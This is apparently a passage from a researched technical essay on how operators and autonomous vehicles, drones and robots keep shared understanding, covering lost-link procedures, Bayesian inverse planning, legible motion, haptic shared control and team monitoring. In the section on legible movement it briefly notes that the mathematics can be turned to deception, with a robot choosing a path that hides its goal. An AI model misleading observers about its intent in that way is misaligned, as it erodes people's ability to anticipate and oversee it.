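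Klein and colleagues use a convoy of two cars, an example adapted from Cohen and Levesque, to show what can go wrong when two people don't agree directly. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he plans to follow Alice. If a third person makes the arrangement, Bob may not be sure that Alice has agreed to it. When she turns down several side streets, he may decide that she is lost and leave. If he takes a wrong turn, she may conclude that he now knows the way and drive on. If they had spoken directly, each could have relied on the other to signal before leaving the convoy.

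Klein and colleagues call such an understanding a "Basic Compact". It commits the parties to making themselves predictable, repairing misunderstandings and giving notice if they drop out. A machine can't make a promise, but its engineers can program the corresponding behavior. For instance, they could have the vehicle at the bridge report a particular mode whenever it abandons the agreed route. An operator who knew this rule would have some reason to treat an ordinary report as a sign that the plan still held.

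Preparation supplies only the common ground that the parties bring to the task. Klein and colleagues also count the current state of the task and what has happened since it began as common ground, which they think people have to keep testing and repairing. An agreement made at the depot becomes less useful as events occur during the trip that only one side observes.

### Moving explanations to a quieter time

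Operators most need an explanation when a machine does something unexpected, which is often when they have the least attention to spare. According to Barber, a scientist at the research company SoarTech, operators' limited capacity during missions also restricts how much they learn and remember about how the software works. Barber and his co-authors therefore offer guidelines for spreading explanations over the time before, during and after a task.

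Before the trip, the operator and the vehicle's planning software could agree on a plan with a decision point. The vehicle drives to the last junction before the bridge, arriving after two minutes. If stationary traffic reaches back to the junction, it takes the detour; otherwise, it takes the bridge. A minute into the trip, the operator can infer where the vehicle is, why it is heading for the junction and what it will do next, which covers all three levels of situation awareness. The vehicle then has to report only departures from the plan, and the operator can tell from its position after the junction whether stationary traffic had reached that point.

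A debriefing after the trip can cover why the vehicle made its choices, which can correct the operator's expectations for the next trip. In a meta-analysis of 46 samples with 2,136 participants, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that debriefing improved people's effectiveness by about 25 per cent compared with control groups. The standardised effect was 0.67, meaning that the average result with debriefing was better than about three quarters of those without it.

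Those figures measure effectiveness, not how much people needed to communicate. Strong human teams in high-risk work often talk less than weaker ones. This may be because shared preparation replaces some messages, or because strong teams run into fewer problems worth discussing. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to randomly assign teams to do more or less planning, give them all the same task and count their messages. Explaining things in advance plausibly saves bandwidth, but the case for it rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

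Shared planning can spread one person's mistake to everyone, and people who have worked hard on a plan may be slow to question it. Unforeseen events can also make the plan unworkable. Suppose a battery fault puts the detour out of the vehicle's range. If the link works, a short message about the fault is enough, because the operator already knows from the plan roughly where the vehicle is and which options it had. If the link has failed, the operator will go on expecting the vehicle to follow a plan it has already abandoned.

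### Lost-link procedures

Regulators and standards bodies have worked out in some detail what a drone should do when it loses contact. A lost-link procedure is a set of rules or a route that the operator loads in advance and the drone follows on its own. The remote pilot can then predict the drone's path without hearing from it, and so can air traffic controllers, who must keep other aircraft out of its way. Manufacturers and operators have not always used the same rules, and George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a student project for the research organisation MITRE, pointed out that this made drones less predictable to controllers.

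A link often deteriorates gradually, so the parties first have to agree on when it counts as lost. Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, in *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, describe a 2020 proposal to a panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). It allowed 30 seconds of inadequate contact within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport, and four minutes elsewhere. They also summarise DO-400, guidance that the American standards body RTCA published in 2023. For a large drone on its way to land, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

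1. When the allowed time runs out, the drone changes its transponder code to 7400.
2. It continues on its current route for a set period, which gives controllers time to move other traffic.
3. It flies to the last point for which it has clearance. If it is already on a published arrival route, it completes that route.
4. It flies to the start of the approach named in its flight plan, follows the approach and lands.

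The transponder code 7400 is an example of a short message that relies on earlier agreement. FAA's *UAS Lost Link*, a notice from the American aviation regulator, reserved it in 2016 for unmanned aircraft that have lost their control link. Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400* explains that a controller who sees the code can look up the procedure that the operator provided before take-off. The code uses four digits that the transponder sends anyway, and the route never has to pass over the failed link.

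Controllers still need time to respond. After a simulation with controllers, Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of UAS Contingency En Route HITL Simulation*, suggested that controllers receive the lost-link information within two minutes, and that the drone not turn for at least four minutes after they receive its route.

A predictable route can still take a drone near more aircraft than other routes would. Sakakeeny and colleagues simulated 99 drone flights into Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas, among recorded traffic from a January morning in 2022. They counted how many other aircraft came within 1,000 feet vertically and 5 nautical miles horizontally of each drone. For drones arriving from Shreveport, the procedure gave a simple, direct route over Dallas-Fort Worth International, one of the world's busiest airports. The median count on that route was 8 aircraft,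 compared with 7 on the normal route and 4 on a longer route around the busy area. With a horizontal limit of 3 nautical miles, the counts were 6, 5 and 3.

These figures indicate how many aircraft a controller or another pilot would have had to move, not how many near-collisions would have occurred, because the recorded aircraft could not react to the drones. Designers therefore have to choose a safe, predictable procedure before they know what the traffic will be like.

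The simulation also modeled only a complete loss of contact in both directions. A simple procedure can fail when contact is lost in only one direction. Suppose the vehicle at the bridge takes the detour if it receives no command for 60 seconds. If only its reports are lost, the operator hears nothing and expects the detour, but the vehicle still receives commands and drives to the bridge.

Adding a rule that the operator stops sending commands after 60 seconds without a report solves this problem. The vehicle then receives no commands, so the operator can be sure, without any acknowledgement, that it has begun the procedure within about two minutes of its last successful report. However, two minutes is half the time it takes to cross by the bridge, and the vehicle may pass the junction before the rule takes effect.

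### When contact returns

Restoring the link does not by itself restore a shared picture of the situation. The remote pilot has been predicting the drone's position from the procedure, but the drone may have left that path to avoid other traffic. Diotalevi (2026), in *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, notes that a drone's collision-avoidance system stays active after a lost link and may react automatically to any aircraft nearby. Controllers may also have rearranged the traffic around the drone. The timeline in DO-400 therefore has a recovery phase, in which the pilot and controllers agree on how to return the drone to its flight plan, and the event ends only when normal operations resume.

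Some regulators require the pilot to take a deliberate step before normal control resumes. Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024) adapts an ICAO standard and applies from 26 November 2026. A brief interruption can end without any action from the pilot. Once the system has declared the link lost, however, both the pilot's station and the aircraft must be notified that contact is back, and the pilot must then act. According to Diotalevi, ICAO's Air Navigation Commission has recommended that related ICAO rules on operating such aircraft be postponed to November 2030.

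Requiring the pilot to act prevents the aircraft from abandoning its procedure as soon as the signal improves, when the pilot may still have outdated information. In the bridge example, the vehicle travels about 140 metres in one ten-second reporting cycle at 50 kilometres an hour, which could take it past the junction. If the operator sends "take the bridge" as soon as the link recovers, the vehicle may turn round on the detour and lose more time than the bridge would save. It would be safer for the vehicle to continue its procedure until the operator has received a new report of its position and mode and then sent a command. This uses the existing messages and delays the command by at most one reporting cycle if the next report gets through.

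The operator would still not learn from that report what the vehicle detected during the silence, such as a traffic jam it passed. Sierra Leone's rules require the aircraft and the controlling station to record the messages used to manage the link and keep them for at least 30 days. If the vehicle also stored what it detected, the operator could go through both records at the debriefing to find where their own understanding of the situation had begun to differ from the vehicle's.

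## Reading beliefs and intent from actions

Plans and manuals do not cover what only one side observes during the trip, so once the vehicle has left, each side's best evidence about the other is often the other's actions. An operator's command depends partly on what the operator believes about the road, and a vehicle's turn depends partly on its destination. Someone who knows how beliefs and goals lead to actions can infer those beliefs and goals from the commands and movements that each side already observes.

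### Inverse planning

Inverse planning reverses the usual step from beliefs and goals to an action by working out which beliefs and goals would make an observed action sensible. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed it as a model of how people make sense of what others do.

The observer starts with a list of possible explanations, each combining a belief with a goal, and gives each one a prior, which is its probability before the action. Each explanation also has a likelihood, the probability that a person with that belief and goal would act in that way. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

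P(belief, goal | action) ∝ P(action | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal)

Dividing each product by their total gives the posterior, the probability of each explanation after the action.

The likelihoods come from a model of how people choose. People don't always pick the best option, so most models assume only that they pick better options more often. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a version in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where cost is the cost of the best plan that starts with that action, given what the person believes. If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the lowest-cost option.

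In the bridge example, an operator who gives "open" a probability of 0.8 expects the bridge to save 2.8 minutes. If such operators order the bridge nine times out of ten, β is about 0.78 per minute. With the same β, an operator who knew that the bridge was blocked, and so expected to lose ten minutes, would order it only about once in 2,500 times. Real operators surely make mistakes this serious more often, because they also press the wrong key or repeat a command out of habit. In the formula, mistakes become rarer as the expected loss of time grows, so a designer should allow for such slips separately.

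### One order, three explanations

Suppose the vehicle has come close enough to detect a closed barrier, so it no longer has any doubt that the bridge is blocked. The operator then orders "take the bridge". The vehicle's software considers three explanations, with illustrative figures:

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of the order | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator thinks the bridge is open | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.75 |
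| Operator knows it is blocked and wants to cross | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.08 |
| Operator knows it is blocked and wants to inspect it | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.17 |

In the first case the operator has a false belief, in the second they have made a slip, and in the third they have a goal that the vehicle didn't expect. The order makes a false belief much more likely and a slip much less likely, but it doesn't help the vehicle distinguish a false belief from a wish to inspect. An operator with either would give the order nine times out of ten, so the false belief remains 4.5 times as likely as the wish to inspect.

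Repeating the order doesn't help much either. If slips are independent, a second identical order changes the posteriors to 0.81, 0.01 and 0.18. This practically rules out a slip, but an operator who wants an inspection can't convey that by repeating "take the bridge".

To tell the explanations apart, the software needs to see an action that is more likely under some of them than others. Suppose the operator's next command is "slow down". An operator planning an inspection would send it with probability 0.8, while an operator fitting either of the other two explanations would send it with probability 0.1. The probability that the operator wants to inspect then rises from 0.17 to 0.62. A designer can look for such commands in advance by checking which existing command would best distinguish each pair of explanations.

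The answer also depends on which explanations the engineers list. If they had never thought of inspections, the software would have calculated from the same order a 90 per cent probability that the operator thought the bridge was open. The engineers could not have told from the calculation that an explanation was missing.

Software can act sensibly without determining which case is true. The detour saves ten minutes in the first two cases, where the operator wants to arrive soon, but defeats the purpose of the trip in the third. With these posteriors, the detour is the better choice as long as missing the inspection is less bad than a 50-minute delay. A vehicle without the authority to depart from an order could still go into hold, and the operator would see this in its next report.

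### Why belief and goal are hard to separate

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, call inferring beliefs and desires from actions "fundamentally ill-posed". In their example, Harold walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open. He may have been almost certain it was closed but needed a book so badly that he went anyway, or he may only have wanted to return one through the night drop box. A stronger desire can make up for a weaker belief, so an observer can't tell from the walk alone how strong either was.

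The same trade-off appears in the operator's choice of route. An operator who cares only about travel time will order the bridge route if they think the probability that the bridge is open is above 0.625. If they also prefer the bridge for some other reason, worth eight minutes to them, they will order it at any probability above 0.125. The vehicle therefore can't infer much about the operator's belief until it has a fair idea of what the operator wants.

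Operator errors make intent harder to infer from actions. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) cites a theoretical result by Armstrong and Mindermann on the difficulty of deducing a person's preferences and rationality together. For example, an operator who wants to arrive early and chooses well will give exactly the same orders as one who wants to arrive late and always chooses badly. The orders fit both explanations, so we dismiss the second only because of what we already assume about people.

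Operators also act within a role. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) points out that standard models use individual tastes to explain why two people share several dishes, and it adds their relationship as a further influence on what they do together. Similarly, if software knew which orders an operator was only passing on from a customer, it could treat those orders as weaker evidence of the operator's beliefs.

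### How closely the mathematics matches human judgment

People routinely infer what others believe and want from their actions. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested whether inverse planning predicts these inferences. Sixteen participants watched animations of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. In one, the student can see a Korean truck from his office but walks past it to check the far spot, which is hidden behind a building. He finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had thought the Mexican truck was in the far spot, although no Mexican truck ever appeared.

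Across 73 such scenarios, the model's estimates correlated with participants' average ratings at 0.91 for the student's desires and 0.78 for his beliefs. A version of the model in which the student always knows where the trucks are had a correlation of 0.72 for desires but about zero for beliefs. Software that assumes the operator already knows the true state of the road will likewise fail to detect the operator's mistaken beliefs.

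A rule based only on the direction of movement did about as well as the full model on beliefs, with a correlation of 0.77. But it did worse on desires and needed ten weights fitted to the participants' answers. In a second experiment, participants could not see the food carts and had to infer the carts' locations from the path of someone who could. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, and the movement rule's was 0.61. An operator with no video would similarly have to infer from the vehicle's path what its sensors have detected.

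These figures measure how closely a model agrees with human observers, not whether either was right. The student was a triangle on a screen, so there were no actual beliefs to check their judgments against. If an operator wants to inspect the bridge, a model and a human colleague might agree that the operator holds a false belief and both be wrong.

Beliefs were also harder to predict than desires in the earlier work. Baker and colleagues suggest this is because actions reveal desires more directly. A thirsty person's hand moves towards the glass, but no movement shows as directly what they think is in it. A vehicle can therefore probably infer where its operator wants it to go sooner than what the operator thinks is on the way.

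### Language models as a source of explanations

Baker and colleagues could list every possible world in their second food-cart experiment because there were only 24. A street has too many possibilities for an engineer to list, which long limited inverse planning to small, well-defined problems. Recent work uses language models to do parts of the calculation. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to supply candidate explanations and likelihoods, then weighs the explanations with Bayes' rule.

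*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies the idea to a robot and a person who build something together while seeing it from different sides. For each goal the person might have, a language model predicts what the person would do, given their view of the construction. The model then compares these predictions with what the person did, and the robot raises the probability of the goals that fit the person's actions.

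Other methods reduce the manual work further. According to *Who Knows What* (2026), one automatically selects which mental variables matter for a question and how they depend on each other. Another trains a model to make the inference in a single pass, using a planner's estimates of how likely each action was. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) addresses the difficulty of following beliefs through many steps.

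A language model might well have suggested the inspection that the vehicle's engineers forgot. But a likelihood of 0.9 from the model is useful only if operators in that situation give the order about nine times out of ten. Engineers can check this against logs of past commands where they know what the operator wanted. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* notes that deep-learning systems sometimes solve tests of this kind by shortcuts, so engineers should also test unusual cases. A system that has learned to answer "false belief" whenever an order looks odd would do well on most trips but fail on the inspection.

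### Mistaken beliefs about how the machine moves

An operator who sees the road accurately may still misunderstand how the vehicle responds to commands. Reddy and colleagues try to infer an operator's beliefs about the machine from the operator's actions. They assume the operator acts almost optimally given those beliefs, then search for a version of the machine's behavior under which the actions would have made sense.

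To avoid confusing beliefs with goals, the method first observes people on tasks with known goals. It needs several tasks because any action in a single task could be explained by a belief that the action leads straight to the target. In a test on a grid of 49 squares, the researchers scrambled a simulated user's controls, so that "left" might move the user down. The software recovered the user's false beliefs about the controls, and did so more accurately with more tasks.

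They then tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The software found that their actions would have been closer to optimal in a slower version of the game. For each key press, it then worked out where the craft would have gone in the slower game and chose the thruster that would bring it closest to that point in the real one. With this help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

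The result is good evidence that the assistance works but weaker evidence about what the players believed. With the assistance, the craft also flew 30 per cent more slowly on average, which may make it easier to land regardless of what the player believes about gravity. Reddy and colleagues mention that people who know the true physics may still plan with a simplified version because the full calculation is too demanding. In the simulation, the researchers knew the user's false beliefs and could check the inferred beliefs against them, but they had no record of what the players believed.

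On the example link, an operator might treat the vehicle's last reported position as its present one. At 50 kilometres an hour, that position can be 140 metres behind the vehicle by the time the next report arrives. The operator would order stops too late, and the vehicle would keep overshooting. Random errors would make some stops too early and others too late, so a long run of overshoots suggests a mistaken belief about the delay. The vehicle can detect this pattern from the commands it already receives if it knows where the operator meant it to stop.

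### What the operator thinks the machine will do

The software may also need a second-order belief, which is an estimate of how the operator expects the vehicle to behave. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether a model could infer such expectations from people's movements. They recruited 102 people to steer a dot across a grid past a virtual robot. They used 10 participants to set up the model and 92 to test it. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed point or chased the participant. Before each set of trials, the researchers explained what the robot would do and checked that the participant had understood.

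From the participant's moves alone, the software picked the right one of the four expectations 45.2 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. The right answer was among its top two 78.5 per cent of the time. Most of its errors were between standing still and heading for a fixed point, or between moving at random and chasing. Only the first two kinds of robot are safe to pass closely. A program that always identified the right pair and then guessed would score 50 per cent, so the participants' moves seem to have revealed mainly whether they thought the robot was safe.

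That could be enough for some purposes, such as noticing that an operator is treating a vehicle on hold as though it might drive off. But all the participants had been told the truth about the robot, so the study didn't test whether software can spot a false expectation. Brooks and Szafir also hoped that modelling people's expectations would help the software work out where those people were going, but found no clear benefit.

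Their method uses only the person's actions. The alternative, which they call open-loop modelling, predicts what the person believes from what they have probably seen. Kolb and Feigh (2024), in *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, did this for a robot that could see only part of a simulated kitchen. They compared a language model with a set of logical statements that the robot kept about the person's knowledge. Both held up fairly well when the robot's view was poor, though both could be more accurate.

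The two approaches can be combined. Suppose the vehicle has switched to late hold, the mode from which "go" lets it choose its own route, and has reported the change with a dedicated code. The link delivers nine in ten reports, and operators notice four in five of those that arrive, so the operator knows about the change with probability 0.72. The operator then sends "go". If an operator who knew would send it with probability 0.2 and one who didn't with probability 0.9, the probability that the operator knows falls to 0.36. The vehicle now has good reason to keep to the operator's route instead of choosing its own.

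The starting figure should also fall with time, since people forget and situations change. The Automotive Research Center's *Estimating and Calibrating Situation Awareness for Improving Human-Robot Teaming Performance* describes a University of Michigan project, completed in 2025, that treated situation awareness as a quantity that grows with information, fades with time and can drop quickly when the surroundings change. The project began with one or two people and up to five ground vehicles searching unknown terrain, and it led to Ali, Robert and Tilbury's *Estimating Situation Awareness for Human-Robot Teaming* (2025). One of the project's aims was to find out when more information makes a team's awareness worse. A vehicle that could estimate awareness well could use the estimate to decide when not to interrupt the operator.

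*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) extends the work on belief estimation beyond the simulated kitchen. It argues that robots outside the laboratory will have to estimate people's awareness passively, preferably without wearable sensors. Designers have thought less about what data robots should have on their human teammates than about what robots should report to them. Expert reviewers noted this imbalance in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026).

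### Corrections as evidence

A correction is especially useful because it shows both what the machine was about to do and what the person preferred. Engineers used to treat a push on a robot's arm as a disturbance, so the arm gave way and then returned to its original plan. In 2017, Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan proposed treating the push as evidence that the robot had the wrong objective. If a person pushes down an arm that is carrying a cup, the robot should infer that it ought to carry cups lower and adjust the rest of its movement. In their user study, robots that learned this way performed better and required less human effort. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) developed the approach further.

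The same reasoning works for routes. A vehicle's planner might add a penalty of w minutes for each left turn across traffic. Suppose it proposes a route that takes 10 minutes with three such turns, and the operator replaces it with one that takes 12 minutes and has none. If the operator is also weighing only travel time and left turns, then 12 must be less than 10 + 3w, so the operator's w is more than 40 seconds. A planner that had been using 10 seconds should raise its figure above 40 so that the operator doesn't have to make the same correction again.

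The operator may have had a different reason, such as news of a burst water main on the first route. The planner would then learn to avoid left turns for no reason. Sometimes the planner can detect this problem from the correction. If the operator had chosen a route that took 13 minutes and had four difficult turns, no positive value of w could explain the choice, and the planner should conclude that its list of criteria is incomplete. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues worked on measuring this problem for robots in 2020. *Who Knows What* describes automatic selection of variables, which might help a planner propose the missing criterion, though the planner would still have to test the proposal on later corrections.

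People's corrections are also imprecise. Someone who pushes a robot's arm down may accidentally tilt the cup it is holding, and a robot that learned from both changes would start tilting cups. Bajcsy and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the robot learn about one feature at a time. A vehicle's planner could do the same, adjusting the criterion that best explains the operator's choice and leaving the others unchanged until it has more evidence.

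Corrections of this kind often concern how to do a job rather than what the job is. Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, argues that earlier research focused on what operators want done and neglected how they want it done. Since the 1990s, researchers have demonstrated "associate systems", software assistants that infer a pilot's goals from the pilot's interactions with the aircraft. According to Schneider, these were hard to redirect when they misread the pilot's intent, partly because the pilot couldn't see what they had inferred. In a simulation of remotely piloted aircraft, he instead estimated how operators ranked a set of quality goals as the situation changed. The estimates were accurate enough by his own rule of thumb to show that the idea is feasible, but the study doesn't show that it would improve a real team's work.

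### Predictable and legible movement

The operator can use the same mathematics to interpret the vehicle's movements, and the vehicle can choose movements that are easy to interpret. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that designers had tended to treat as one. Predictable motion is what an observer would expect if they already knew the robot's goal. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

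A robot's most predictable path can conflict with the path that best shows its goal. When a robot reaches for one of two bottles that stand close together, the predictable path is a straight line. But for most of the way, a straight line to the right-hand bottle is also a good path to the left-hand one. A path that swings out to the right makes the goal clear much sooner, but someone who already knew the goal would not expect it.

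Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn this into a calculation. For each possible goal, the observer adds the cost of the path so far to the cost of the cheapest way to finish, and subtracts the cost of the cheapest path from the start. The result is the effort that the robot would have wasted if that were its goal. The probability of a goal is proportional to its prior times exp(−waste). The legibility score is then the average probability of the true goal over the whole movement:

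legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t), for example the time remaining, is larger near the start, so a path scores well if it reveals the goal early. A program starts with the most predictable path and bends it step by step to raise the score. These adjustments produce the exaggerated swing to one side without anyone programming it explicitly.

### Tests with observers

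To test the definitions, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online. Each watched a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reach for one of two nearby targets. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They scored more for an earlier correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. Their average score was 6.75 for legible paths and 5.73 for predictable ones; random guessing would have given 2.5. The difference was statistically significant, but the type of path accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

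Other participants drew the path they expected before watching the video, then rated how well the two matched. The paths designed to be predictable scored 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale, again a small effect, and the improvement appeared for the dot and the human but not for HERB. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle and got five different answers. One expected it to reach from the right, because its big hand would otherwise knock over the other object, and another thought it would move one joint at a time. To match expectations that vary this much from person to person, a robot must either learn what each observer expects or teach them what to expect.

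A movement can also be exaggerated too much. In a second study, with usable data from 297 people, the researchers compared seven paths for the dot, each with a different limit on how far it could depart from the most efficient path. Legibility improved as they raised the limit to 40, but not beyond that. They then showed 90 people only the first half of a path. Those who saw the path with the highest limit, 320, were less confident than those who saw the path with a limit of 40, and more inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither target. The formula did not allow for observers considering that possibility. The vehicle made the same mistake at the bridge when its list of explanations left out inspections.

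Within those limits, legible movement seems to help people work with robots. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance on a physical task shared by people and a robot, and increased people's trust and comfort. The thesis also extends the mathematics to deception, since a robot that can calculate how clearly a path reveals its goal can choose one that hides it.

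The planner needs a model of what the observer considers efficient, and that model failed for HERB. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* uses a language model to judge whether a person's actions fit a goal. Such a model could in principle judge a robot's planned movement the same way before the robot moves. Engineers would still have to compare its judgments with those of real observers.

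### What legible movement costs

Dragan and Srinivasa measure the efficiency lost to legibility using squared speeds along the path, and they controlled for timing in the videos, so their results don't show how many seconds legible motion adds. Some of the extra time comes from the longer path. An arm that bends 10 centimetres to one side halfway through a 50-centimetre reach travels about 54 centimetres, which takes 8 per cent longer at the same speed. Legible motion may also be less safe. In one of their examples, the legible path passes closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect.

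For the vehicle at the bridge, both routes share a road for the first two minutes, so an operator with no other information can only give each a probability of 0.5 until the vehicle reaches the last junction. Suppose a side street after one minute also leads to the detour, and turning there wastes one minute if the vehicle is taking the detour and three if it is going to the bridge. If each wasted minute makes the turn less likely by a factor of e, seeing the vehicle turn raises the operator's probability for the detour to e⁻¹ ÷ (e⁻¹ + e⁻³), or 0.88. If the operator is certain of the route after two minutes with or without the turn, taking the side street raises the legibility score of the whole trip from 0.82 to 0.89.

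The vehicle travels for an extra minute to show its intent a minute sooner, which is worthwhile only if the operator can use that minute, perhaps to send a mechanic the right way. One of the link's spare mode codes could convey the same intent earlier without adding travel time. An operator who sees a position every ten seconds would also miss a subtler signal, such as an early change of lane. Legible movement is therefore most useful to people who watch the machine continuously and receive no messages from it, such as a pedestrian at a crossing or someone working beside a robot arm.

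### Force on a shared control

In haptic shared control, the operator and the machine move the same stick or wheel, and each can feel or measure the other's force. The machine pushes the stick towards its target position. The operator can go along with it or push back, and the machine can infer from the resistance that the operator wants something else. The same hand movement controls the vehicle and carries information in both directions.

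A simple model treats each party as a spring that pulls the stick toward its preferred position, with a force equal to its stiffness times the stick's distance from that position. If the operator's preferred position is 10 degrees to the left, the machine's is 10 degrees to the right and both are equally stiff, the stick settles in the middle. Where a road forks left to a bridge and right to a detour, that would steer the vehicle straight into the barrier between them. Averaging works well for small differences in adjustment but very badly when the parties have chosen different goals, so the design needs a rule for who prevails. In their review of shared control, Losey, McDonald and colleagues accordingly treat arbitration as a separate problem, alongside detecting intent and communicating it.

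Reading intent from force involves the same ambiguity as reading it from commands. A stiff arm aiming for a nearby position can produce the same force as a relaxed arm aiming for a distant one. The machine can tell them apart by letting the stick move a little and measuring how the force changes. If the operator pushes with 10 newtons at the centre and 5 newtons once the stick has moved 5 degrees in that direction, their stiffness is 1 newton per degree and they want the stick at 10 degrees. This assumes that the operator hasn't changed their mind or relaxed their grip between the two measurements. Even then, the measurements don't show why the operator wants the stick there.

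At Nagoya, the first officer felt resistance in the control wheel, which signaled a conflict but didn't reveal what the autopilots were trying to do. Two parties can quickly detect a disagreement through force, but they usually need another channel to find out what it is about.

Force feedback also depends on timing. If the machine's push arrives late, the operator reacts to a disagreement that has already passed, and the two can start swinging the stick back and forth. The vehicle at the bridge reported only once every ten seconds, so it could not send its operator useful forces. Where the desk already has a motorised stick, software there can calculate the force from a local model of the vehicle without sending anything extra over the link. The force then reflects the plan the model predicts, and if the vehicle has changed its plan since the last report, the stick will push firmly in the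 wrong direction.

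## Reading the machine's state from routine messages and silence

An operator who can't watch a machine move, or feel its movement through a control stick, may still tell what it is doing from messages it sends for other reasons. This is easier if the operator knows the machine's plan and which events would prompt a message. The operator can then also treat the absence of an expected message as evidence.

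### Following a team by overhearing it

Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing*, built a system called Overseer that follows a team of software agents in this way. In a simulated evacuation of civilians from a threatened area, eight agents flew helicopters, and others planned routes, looked up threats or passed on a human commander's instructions. The agents ran on computers in different parts of the United States, and before Overseer, their operators sometimes had to make frantic phone calls to each other to check on a run.

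The obvious solution was for every agent to report its state. For a team of 11 agents and a run of 15 minutes, Kaminka and colleagues compared the traffic this would create with what the agents already sent each other:

| Source of information | Messages per run |
|---|---|
| Every agent reports at short, regular intervals | About 50,000 |
| Every agent reports each time it starts or ends a plan | About 2,000 |
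| Routine messages between the agents | About 100 |

Overseer used only the routine messages, each of which announced that an agent was starting or ending a plan. The agents changed state about twenty times for every message they sent, so Overseer had to infer the unannounced changes.

Overseer uses a plan hierarchy, a tree that breaks the mission into smaller and smaller steps and shows which steps can follow which. The tree for the evacuation had about 40 team plans. The engineers already had this tree because they had used it to coordinate the agents. At each moment, Overseer estimates the probability that each step is under way.

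Overseer assumes that each message is true, but a message may still be ambiguous. The helicopters land once to pick up the civilians and again to drop them off, and "starting to land" could refer to either. Overseer weighs each possibility by how likely the team was to have reached that point and how likely it was to announce the step there. Suppose Overseer had assigned a probability of 0.6 that the team had just finished the outward flight and 0.2 that it had just finished the return flight. If the team is equally likely to announce both landings, the probabilities become 0.75 for the pick-up and 0.25 for the drop-off.

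When no message arrives, Overseer shifts some probability to later steps. It assumes that a step is equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has lasted. If a flight takes a minute on average, the chance that it is still under way after a minute of silence is about 37 per cent. This assumption makes the calculation fast but is often wrong. Some flights in the simulation took 15 seconds and others almost two minutes, and when the route planner crashed, the other agents waited a long time before giving up on it.

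### Assuming that teammates agree

Kaminka and colleagues first tracked each agent separately, using only that agent's own messages. The result was right less than 4 per cent of the time. Most agents rarely sent anything, so errors in the estimated timing built up.

They then assumed that team members carry out their joint plans together. If one transport helicopter announces that it has started its transport work, Overseer infers that the other transports have started too. That work is part of a larger step that the transports share with their armed escorts, so Overseer also infers that the escorts have started escorting. One message thus updates the estimate for every helicopter. The assumption also greatly reduces computation. With 40 plans and 11 agents, there are at most 40 ways for all the agents to be doing the same thing, but about 400 quadrillion ways to assign plans to them individually.

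Overseer also predicts messages. Whichever helicopter finds the civilians first will tell the others, so until one sends that message, Overseer can infer that the whole team is still searching, even though it may be impossible to predict which helicopter will find them. Overseer learned which steps the agents announce from a recording of their announcements in an earlier run.

### How well overhearing worked

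In ten runs, Kaminka and colleagues compared the state that Overseer ranked most likely with the team's actual state at 22 to 45 points per run. Overseer was right 84 per cent of the time on average, and 72 to 97 per cent in individual runs, when it combined the timing model, the assumption of agreement and the predicted messages. The assumption of agreement alone had raised accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from combining the three.

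The predicted messages helped less in two runs where more agents crashed or stopped responding. Overseer had learned its predictions from successful runs, and a team recovering from a failure sends different messages. This is a serious limitation, because an operator most needs to know the team's state when something has gone wrong. Engineers could include failed runs in the training data, though rare failures would still provide few examples.

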